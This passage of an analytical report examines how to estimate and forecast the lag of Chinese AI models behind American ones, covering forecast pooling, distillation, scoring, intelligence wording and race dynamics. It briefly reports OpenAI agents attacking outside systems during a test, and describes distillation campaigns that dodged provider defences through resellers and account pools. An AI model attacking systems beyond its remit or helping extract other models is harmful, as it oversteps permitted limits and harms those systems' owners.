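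Pushing a pooled forecast towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremising, can make a bigger difference. The idea is that each person has only part of the evidence and so stays too close to the middle. The analyst raises the pooled odds to a power a that is greater than 1:

adjusted odds = (pooled odds)^a

The pooled 71% becomes 79% when *a* is 1.5 and 85% when *a* is 2. Ville Satopää and colleagues tested their formula in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014) on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and found it more accurate than several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

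That result does not justify extremising every estimate of Chinese AI. The 1,300 forecasters answered questions about public events, and many probably knew different things. If three officials have read the same classified report, their average already reflects all the evidence they have, and moving it closer to 0% or 100% creates false confidence.

The formula also assumes a starting point of 50%. Suppose three analysts begin at 20%, see independent evidence and all end at 30%. Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of 56%, because each found a reason to raise the estimate. Extremising the 30% with a = 1.5 would lower it to 22%.

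### Delphi rounds and prediction markets

Analysts can also exchange information before anyone combines their answers. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague.

In an early RAND experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their final ones from 167 to 360. Nobody could check the answer, so the experiment showed that the Delphi method produces agreement, but not whether it improves accuracy. There is some evidence that it does. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the research in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of individual answers in 12 studies,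 less accurate in two and equally accurate in two.

Exchanging reasons helps most when experts have different evidence, but one persuasive expert who is mistaken can sway everyone after the first round. The organiser should therefore keep the original answers and ask each expert what they based their answer on.

A prediction market pools judgements through prices. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 70 cents, traders collectively give the event a probability of about 70%. The US intelligence agencies have run an internal prediction market. In a 2018 study, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared its forecasts with those in written intelligence reports on the same questions. The reports seldom gave probabilities, so five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those estimates.

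David Mandel reanalysed the data in 2019 and found that the five readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and that the probabilities they attributed to the reports closely followed their own opinions. The study may therefore have measured how hard the reports were to interpret as much as how accurate they were.

In a larger trial, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events, either by trading in prediction markets or by stating probabilities in polls. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the markets once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and adjusted the result for over- or underconfidence.

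Either method could forecast whether CAISI will report that a Chinese model has passed a particular test. Both work less well for withheld capability, because a market can't pay out on a fact that nobody will establish. An adversary could also bet in a public market to move the price, which might cost much less than building a decoy data centre.

### When to keep two scenarios

Sometimes estimates differ because they rest on rival explanations, and their average may describe a situation that nobody believes exists. Suppose the PLA stops publishing contracts for an AI command system. One analyst thinks it cancelled the project, so no units have the system. Another thinks it made the project secret and that 40 units have the system. If the explanations are equally likely, the average is 20 units. A commander who prepares for 20 will have wasted effort if the project was cancelled and will be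 badly underprepared if it wasn't.

An analyst can still reasonably combine the probabilities of a single event. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of appearing in next year's exercises if the PLA cancelled it (the cancellation might be reversed) and a 60% chance if the project is secret. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the overall probability is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60%, or about 33%. The analyst should report both scenarios alongside that figure so that readers know what evidence to look for. Suppose a supplier then advertises for engineers to maintain the system, and such an advertisement is four times as likely if the project is secret. The probability that the project is secret rises from 50% to 80%, but the estimate for that scenario stays at 40 units.

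## From an estimate of today to a forecast, and how to score it

The simplest forecast is that the lag will stay as it is. Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months in mid-2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached the top of Epoch AI's index in November, so if the lag holds, an equally capable Chinese model should appear in about June 2027.

### How steady has the lag been?

Epoch AI measures China's lag from the day American models surpassed the best Chinese model's level. The lag was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and it later fell to as little as four. Alibaba's best model of July 2025 scored 145.3, and leading Chinese models released over the next five months scored about the same, so the lag grew by a month each month. By December, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

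A forecaster who had always said "seven months" would have been right on average, but off by seven months at the worst point and by three at the best. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, after two years of narrowing. The institute took that estimate from outside data, so the estimate may partly repeat Epoch AI's.

All these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts them with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. On CAISI's scale, American models were gaining about 60 points a month, so a seven-month lag is a gap of about 420 points. If Chinese models also gain 60 points a month, they will reach the present American level in seven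 months, but at 45 a month they would need more than nine. The forecast therefore depends on what has let Chinese companies keep pace and whether it will last.

### What keeps Chinese models close

According to Epoch AI, a company with few chips can overtake the leader only by finding better algorithms and data faster than the leader. Copying the leader's methods, or training on its models' outputs, mainly helps a company catch up. In December 2026 ChinaTalk compared Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. These developers can buy training data for much less a few months after the leaders bought it, use techniques the leaders have already proved, and distil the leaders' models.

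Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Distillation is attractive because it lets a company train on the resulting answers and skip much of the trial and error. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This is good evidence that distillation can greatly improve a weak model, but not that it can bring a strong one up to the frontier.

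In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said the companies had hidden their location by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and had spread their requests over pools of premium accounts. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that the agencies also said distillation made development significantly faster, but that claim is too vague to use in a forecast.

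The volume of tokens alone isn't enough to determine how much the companies gained. Billions of tokens is little compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it trained V3, since ten billion would be less than 0.1% of that. But DeepSeek's experiment showed that a small, well-chosen set of examples can teach a model a lot.

China's commerce ministry denied the accusation and replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Several leading Chinese developers also deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. The ministry and the developers would probably deny it even if it were true, so their denials should barely change an estimate. The accusation deserves more weight because, like Anthropic's claim about Alibaba, it could be checked against company logs, though the logs would not show how much the Chinese models gained.

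Some researchers with less at stake think distillation matters less than the agencies believe. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation gives a model a very good start in reasoning, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February "very mixed", but says the companies may have made other requests that Anthropic did not trace.

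### Where the figure of 13 to 14 months comes from

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had no American work to follow. It gets the larger figure by adding the estimated benefit of following to the measured lag. It relies mainly on the Institute for Progress's estimate, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with small models, that distillation recovers about half, or 6.5 months, of the 13-month lead expected from a 16-fold American advantage in computing power. ChinaTalk puts the full benefit slightly higher because it also includes cheaper data, stolen secrets and borrowed ideas.

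One way to check this is to work out what lag the chips alone would produce, at 3.25 months for each doubling, and subtract the lag that testers measure:

benefit of following = 3.25 × log₂(computing ratio) − 6.5

The answer depends heavily on the ratio, and estimates of it differ. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), also published by the Institute for Progress, put the American lead at about tenfold in August. ChinaTalk's own chip count in April implied a lead of less than sevenfold.

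| American lead in computing | Lag expected from chips alone | Left for following to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 4.3 months |
| 7 times | 9.1 months | 2.6 months |

The first row exactly matches the institute's estimate for distillation. This is weak confirmation, because the institute had little direct evidence and the measured lag was already public.

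National totals may also be the wrong thing to compare. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies, and argues that the amount in a single project matters most. It puts OpenAI's share of the world's advanced computing at 5 to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. That is a lead of five to ten times, or 7.5 to 10.8 months by the same rule.

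Other estimates seem to support ChinaTalk's but may share its origins. Saif Khan told Hindustan Times reporters that the gap could almost double without distillation. He also co-wrote the August report, in which Fist and colleagues valued distillation at about seven months and attributed the figure to a "US industry estimate". American developers want action against Chinese rivals, so they benefit from a high estimate.

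Chinese companies might instead be better at using computing power efficiently. ChinaTalk rejects this explanation, citing Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who argues that companies with more chips can run more experiments and so should find improvements at least as quickly. But companies that are short of chips have a stronger reason to look for efficiencies. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that efficiency was much more central to Chinese research than to American research, largely out of necessity.

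The skills in which Chinese models do best are some evidence that following matters. MiniMax made about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, and concentrated on coding agents. ChinaTalk thinks coding is also where China is closest to the United States. However, Chinese companies might have done well at coding anyway, because a computer can check whether code works, which makes reinforcement learning unusually effective. Overall, the evidence is consistent with following providing a benefit of between about three and seven months.

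### If following gets harder

Even if the higher figure is right, the lag wouldn't jump to 13 months on the day American companies cut off access. It would grow only as fast as Chinese progress fell behind. If Chinese models improve at a fraction s of the American pace, then after t months:

lag = starting lag + (1 − s) × t

If the lag is seven months today and Chinese models improve half as fast as American ones, it would reach 13 months after a year. If they improve 80% as fast, it would reach 9.4 months.

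American companies have made distillation harder. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Both companies benefit from appearing to have the problem under control, but the Hindustan Times reports that the measures may cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, which a company would be unlikely to give up for appearances.

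A 90% cut could still leave a lot of data. Five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months, and a tenth of that is 18 million. The February campaigns, which Anthropic thought serious enough to publicise, involved about 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts, as Toner (2026) told a Senate committee. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects its coding ability less, because customers still see the steps it takes. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences.

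Curbs on chips push in the same direction. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia have had spare capacity since Washington tightened its rules on renting to Chinese companies, which suggests those companies have lost access. Rented chips provided about a fifth of China's computing, and a third of the computing suitable for training the most advanced models. By the rule of 3.25 months per doubling, losing all of them would set China back one to two months. The title of ChinaTalk's November study of rentals, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, implies a much larger effect, so the rule may undervalue the best chips China can get.

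Z.ai's reported delays may be an early sign of this shortage. If American companies held models back for an extra six months, the public lag would shrink at first, but Chinese developers would also lose about six months of newer models to learn from, which would tend to widen the lag again.

### A forecast with two scenarios

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that Chinese companies get round most of these barriers and stay about 6.5 months behind, and a 40% chance that the barriers hold and the lag grows to about nine months. The mean is:

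0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.5 months

A mean of 7.5 months is a poor guide to action. If a new American model could break into hospital networks, officials would want hospitals to repair the flaws before a Chinese model could do the same. For illustration, we can assume that the wait for the Chinese model follows a bell curve around the centre of each scenario, with a standard deviation of one month, so about two-thirds of outcomes fall within a month of the centre.

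| Hospitals finish repairs after | Chance that the Chinese model comes first |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 10% |
| 6.5 months | 30% |
| 7.5 months | 53% |
| 9 months | 80% |

Officials who planned around the mean would probably finish too late. To reduce that risk to 10%, they would have to finish two months sooner. If the forecaster had instead given a single scenario centred on 7.5 months, with the same standard deviation, the risk at 5.5 months would be only 2%. The original forecast makes an early Chinese model about four times as likely as this single-scenario forecast does, although both have the same mean.

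### Signs that should change the weights

The forecaster should decide in advance which events would favour each scenario, and what else could explain them.

| What to watch | Favours 6.5 months | Favours nine months | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of Claude access at transfer stations | Steady or falling | Rising sharply | A change in demand from ordinary users |
| Next major models from Z.ai and DeepSeek | On time | Months late | A security review in Beijing |
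| Data centres in South-East Asia | Chinese customers return | Capacity stays empty | Weaker demand everywhere |
| Scores on new held-out tests | Chinese gains match American ones | Chinese gains are smaller | Testers changed the mix of tasks |
| Huawei chips | A leading model trained on them | Developers still wait for Nvidia chips | Smuggling or stockpiles |

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Z.ai's next major model is at least three months late in the 6.5-month scenario and a 60% chance in the nine-month one. Such a delay would favour the nine-month scenario by a likelihood ratio of 2, raising its probability from 40% to 57% and the mean from 7.5 to about 7.9 months.

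### How to score a forecast

One outcome can't show whether a forecast of 60% was any good, so a forecaster needs a score over many questions. The Brier score, which Miller used for the nuclear estimates, is:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely can expect to score 0.24 by saying 60%, and 0.33 by saying 90%.

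The score combines two skills. A forecaster has good calibration if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Good discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If b is the share of all the events that happen, then:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

To calculate the first two terms, the scorer groups the forecasts by the probability given. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and b.

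Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which 30 happen. Ana says 30% every time. Ben says 50% for 50 of the events, of which 25 happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 happen. Cara sorts the events as Ben does but says 80% for the first group and 0% for the second.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
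| Cara | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Cara can tell likely events from unlikely ones as well as Ben can, but her overconfidence makes her score worse than Ana's, who did not try to tell them apart.

Some sets of questions are much easier than others, so a score means little without a comparison. For Chinese AI, the natural comparison is the forecast that the lag will stay at seven months. An analyst who can't beat that forecast adds nothing to it, even with secret sources.

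### How accurate are analysts and AI forecasters?

The best evidence on intelligence analysts' forecasts is *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Both calibration and discrimination were very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Adjusting the probabilities afterward removed much of this underconfidence.

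This is almost the opposite of the overconfidence that Friedman found among officials. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own subjects, with time to think and colleagues to check their work, whereas Friedman's officials answered a quick survey. The Canadian analysts also chose what to forecast, so some of their success may reflect easy questions. Barnes had also managed the unit that wrote the reports, so he had an interest in the result.

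AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, which an AI had never won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a lead of 20 in spring 2025.

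An agency could therefore have AI systems update hundreds of forecasts every day, which would be too expensive with people. But these contests used questions with public answers, and an AI forecaster has no special access to a rival's unreleased models. If it reads the internet, it will also read whatever the rival has planted there.

### Scoring forecasts about secrets

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes only if they find out what happened. They usually do for released models, provided they chose a clear test. In 2025 Lennart Heim wrote in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that China would "likely match" American models that year. It did not on Epoch AI's index, where the leading Chinese models scored about 145 in December and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. If "likely" meant 70%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49, which is poor. But Heim named no test, and his main argument was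 that America's larger stock of chips would matter more than such comparisons.

Fist and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that Chinese organisations would be able to use a model as capable as Claude Mythos widely by the end of the year. GLM-5.3 came out that month and did almost as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so by that test the forecast came true early. But on Epoch AI's hacking index it was six to seven months behind, level with American models from before Mythos Preview's announcement in April. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* is also hard to score. It considers whether a Chinese company will lead "a major leaderboard", and Kimi K3's first place for web-page code in July may or may not count.

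For a withheld model, the analyst can forecast something observable that depends on the secret. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese company already has an unreleased model that can solve Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardened network. If it does, there is a 70% chance that a tester will publish a pass by the end of June 2027. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%, because the company might build one in time. The forecast for a published pass is:

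0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 28%

The agency can score the 28% forecast in July. A pass would also raise the probability that the model already existed from 30% to 75%, and no pass would lower it to about 13%. However, a bad score could mean that the analyst misjudged either whether the model existed or how willing the company was to release it.

Some secrets come out later, so the analyst should keep a dated record of each forecast, with the exact question, the probability and the evidence behind it. Without one, people tend to remember having been closer to the truth, or pick the most flattering comparison, as the CIA's director did after the Soviet atomic test. In November 2026, an analyst in Beijing might have recorded a 22% chance that American companies had secretly found weaknesses in widely used encryption. That forecast would have scored 0.61 when the companies confirmed in December that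 they had. Outsiders cannot yet score the same forecast made in July, because the companies have not said when they found them.

Disclosures are also a biased sample. Companies and defectors reveal secrets that exist, but people seldom announce that a suspected project never existed. If an agency scored only forecasts about secrets that came out, an analyst who always said 100% would get a perfect score. The agency should therefore look just as hard for evidence that disproves old suspicions, such as a company's later account of when it trained each model. It should also publish the average score together with the number of forecasts it still can't score.

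## Reporting the estimate and acting on it

An accurate estimate does little good if the official who reads it misunderstands it. Yugoslavia had broken with Moscow, and in March 1951 the American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on it that year by the Soviet Union or its allies "should be considered a serious possibility".

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalls that a few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the policy planning head, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had agreed on the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

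Because the attack never came, a board member who meant 20% would have a Brier score of 0.04, and one who meant 80% would have a score of 0.64. Nobody can score the sentence they both approved, because it didn't state a probability.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave each phrase a number. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some of their colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought words could convey only a general impression and many readers would ignore the definitions. Kent admitted they had a point about readers, and gave up trying to get an official vocabulary adopted.

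### Probability and confidence

US agencies now have such a vocabulary in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It has two sets of terms, and analysts may use either but should not mix them.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
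| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The table helps only readers who know it. In this vocabulary "unlikely" can mean a 45% chance, but many people would ignore a danger that experts described with that word. The simplest remedy is to print the number beside the word.

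Probability is how likely a claim is to be true, while confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but should have low confidence in a 50% estimate that a secret project exists if they chose that number because there is almost no evidence either way.

The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. But it doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. NIU, the intelligence agencies' university, found that agencies use the terms inconsistently as a result.

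An estimate is more useful if the report also says how far further work might move it. Suppose two analysts both give a 25% chance that a Chinese company has a certain model. One has several independent sources, and another month of work would probably leave the estimate between 20% and 30%. The other has only general arguments, and another month could move the estimate to 5% or 60%. An official who must decide today should treat the two estimates alike, but one who can wait has much more to gain from waiting in the second case.

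### Rewriting a vague judgement

A typical warning might read: "China may be close to having AI that could threaten critical networks." It gives no date, no threshold and no probability, and "could threaten" fits almost any hacking tool. A usable version, with illustrative probabilities, might read:

> It is unlikely (25%, with a plausible range of 15% to 35%) that on 31 December 2026 any company based in mainland China had an unreleased model that could take control of UK AISI's Zero Energy network, without human help, in at least half of ten attempts. Two OpenAI models have done this. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 long attack scenarios in tests by the security firm Irregular, but its developer has had several months to improve on it. Confidence is low because no outsider has tested the unreleased models. The main assumption is that Chinese developers release their best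 models within about three months. If they wait nine months, the probability is closer to 45%. The estimate would rise sharply if a Chinese model's pass were published early in 2027, and would fall to about 10% if the next models from Z.ai and Moonshot also failed at long attacks.

The range shows where the estimate would probably end up after a reasonable amount of further work. The directive also requires analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if that assumption is wrong, and say whether the judgement has changed since the last report. The report should also note any disagreement from another agency, as the 1961 missile estimate did in its footnotes.

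### When an uncertain estimate is enough to act on

Suppose an official can pay for urgent repairs to hospital networks. The repairs cost 10 and would prevent a loss of 50 if the Chinese model exists. Without them, the expected loss is the probability p that the model exists multiplied by 50. The repairs are therefore worthwhile if:

p × 50 > 10, or p > 20%

More generally, a precaution is worth taking if the probability exceeds its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If the repairs worked only 60% of the time, they would prevent an expected loss of 30, and the threshold would rise to 33%.

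With a threshold of 20%, every danger rated "unlikely" under the directive justifies the repairs, so an official who sees that word and does nothing could be making an expensive mistake.

The estimate of 25% is above the threshold, so an official who has to decide now should pay for the repairs. But the range of 15% to 35% includes probabilities below it, so more intelligence could change the decision. Suppose further collection would move the estimate to either 15% or 35%, with equal chances. At 35% the official would still pay 10. At 15% the official would skip the repairs and accept an expected loss of 7.5. The average cost would be 8.75 instead of 10, so the collection is worth up to 1.25.

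If a source could settle the question, the official would pay 10 only in the 25% of cases where the model existed, for an average cost of 2.5. Such a source would be worth up to 7.5. Both figures assume that nobody attacks while the official waits.

If the whole range had been between 25% and 35%, collection that only narrowed it would not have affected this decision, because the official would have paid for the repairs anyway. Agencies can use this reasoning to send scarce satellites and spies where new evidence could change a decision, even if other estimates are more uncertain.

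### Caution belongs in the decision

Missing a real danger often does more harm than a false alarm. The cost-loss rule already accounts for this by lowering the threshold for acting, so the analyst doesn't need to raise the estimate as well. If the loss in the example were 100 instead of 50, the threshold would fall from 20% to 10%.

Suppose the analyst believes the probability is 8% but reports 15% to be safe. The official compares 15% with the 10% threshold and pays 10 to avoid an expected loss of 8. Both have allowed for the same danger, and they may not realise it.

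An estimate inflated to prompt one decision also misleads readers who face others. A general whose countermeasure costs 40 and would avert a loss of 50 should act only if the probability of that loss is above 80%. A hospital director may have a threshold of 5%. Both can use the same honest estimate, because each can compare it with their own threshold.

In a race, it may not be clear whether overestimating or underestimating a rival is the more cautious error. Overestimating Chinese AI might lead a government to repair its networks sooner, but it might also lead the government to drop safety tests on its own models to stay ahead.

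### Pressure from policymakers

Officials who have already chosen a policy want estimates that support it. They can get these by asking the same question again whenever they dislike the answer, demanding much stronger evidence for unwelcome findings, or promoting the analysts they agree with, so they seldom need to order anyone to change a number. Analysts may then anticipate what their readers want without anyone telling them.

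One sign of pressure is a change in definitions that produces a convenient result. In 1967 American commanders in Vietnam resisted any official count of enemy forces much above 300,000, because they had been reporting progress. CIA analysts thought the true number was far higher. The CIA eventually accepted an estimate that excluded part-time militia, which made the enemy look smaller although nobody had found fewer fighters. AI analysts would be doing the same if they dropped a test from the comparison because a Chinese model had done too well or too badly on it.

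Another sign is an estimate that moves further than the new evidence can explain. For example, a rise from 20% to 60% requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 6. If the analysts can't identify that evidence, something else has probably moved the estimate. They may have found a mistake in their earlier reasoning, but then they should be able to explain it.

Directive 203 prohibits analysis that serves a particular policy, and gives analysts an ombuds, an official who hears confidential complaints about bias or political interference. Analysts outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first, unless they think those would not keep the complaint confidential. An ombuds can help someone who knows that a manager has changed a judgement, but is less useful when analysts censor themselves, because there is no order to complain about.

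Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any government project to build human-level AI should include a division that tracks adversaries' progress. The division's analysts would be close to people who understand the technology. But the project would benefit if they found a rival close behind, because that is a good argument for a larger budget and fewer delays. An agency outside the project should probably make its own estimate.

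### How estimates change the race

Acting on an estimate can also change the capabilities it describes. If Washington overestimates Chinese AI and speeds up its own AI development, Beijing may see this and speed up as well, and the original estimate will then look more accurate than it was.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a related danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability. The team with the highest result wins, and its level of safety is the probability that the world avoids a disaster.

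A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each of which knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That would give it an expected value of about s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). It will stay behind if:

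s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore adopt a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4, the chance of avoiding disaster is 40% if the enmity is 1 and 80% if it is 0.5.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. When both teams know the race is close, they know a small cut in safety can decide the race, whereas a team that doesn't know who is ahead gains little from such a cut because it would rarely change the outcome.

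The table gives the model's average chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere in the range shown.

| Capability range | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Both races are more dangerous when the teams have knowledge than when they have none. But governments already know a good deal about their own country's AI, so the relevant comparison for them is between knowing only that and also knowing about the rival's. Learning about the rival raises the danger from 33% to 42% in the first race. In the second, it lowers the danger from 56% to 42%, because a team that discovers it is far ahead no longer has to cut safety as a precaution.

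Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager returned to the question in a later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They also assumed that competitors can trade safety for speed, and compared races in which states know each other's capabilities with races in which they don't. They found that this knowledge can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the conditions.

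Neither model is a good reason for a government to stop estimating its rival's AI capabilities. Both assume that what competitors learn is true, while a real government will act on rumours and boasts if it has nothing better. The earlier model also assumes that a single winner takes everything, that the teams can't negotiate and that the follower doesn't learn from the leader, all of which are doubtful for the United States and China.

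The models suggest that the same information can be reassuring when one side is far ahead and dangerous when the race is close. Bick and Potter point out that close races are also the hardest to assess. If an estimate of the lead could be wrong by three months either way, an analyst can be sure who is ahead when the estimated lead is a year but not when it is two months. A government also could not safely publish only the reassuring estimates, because its rival would soon take silence to mean that the race was close.

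### Does the American lead leave room to slow down?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during a test that summer. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

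But in a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible and supports export controls. His company would benefit commercially from controls on its Chinese rivals, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The race model gives a similar result, since the leader can be only as careful about safety as its lead allows. In practice, nobody knows the lead exactly. The earlier estimate of the lag between unreleased models, which allowed for release delays, was 5 to 10.5 months. If American progress slowed to half its present speed and Chinese progress continued unchanged, China would catch up after 10 to 21 months. By then the slowdown would have delayed American progress by 5 to 10.5 months, which is less than the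 year or two that Amodei hoped for.

The limit is looser if Chinese progress depends on American progress. ChinaTalk argues that this makes slowing down more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. Suppose halving the American pace also cut the Chinese pace by a quarter, because China would have fewer new models and methods to copy. China would then need 20 to 42 months to catch up, and the slowdown would delay American progress by 10 to 21 months. The possible delay therefore depends as much on how closely Chinese progress is tied to American progress as on the size of the lead.

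ChinaTalk also points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power, so giving up a large share of its computing power sets a country back less than one might expect. By the rule of 3.25 months per doubling, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about 3.25 months.

Any of these estimates leaves ample time for smaller measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports Amodei saying that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. One such wait would delay development by at most three months, and probably less, because work could continue with older models. But repeating the wait for every generation could use up a short lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety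 Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures are too small to decide the race.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any measurement would settle the argument. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from their policies that the answer was "the larger, the better".

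Qian thinks this is because people keep finding new reasons to fear that China is winning, regardless of the test results. For example, they point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack. They also cite China's data, but Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and companies in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian says that people who argue this way mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for usable capabilities.

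Her account of what people in Washington think rests mainly on conversations during one trip and on her reading of American policy. Some of the anxiety is reasonable, because public tests don't measure withheld models. "The larger, the better" is also a sensible goal, since a larger lead gives more time. But it becomes a problem when people treat it as a condition for slowing down, because no lead can ever meet it.

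Others draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks estimated six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". President Trump has also opposed slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei still wanted slower development but again rejected a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that the lead over China is large enough for reasonable precautions. He thinks the lead is safer than Amodei suggests, because China might catch up but be unable to push the frontier much further alone.

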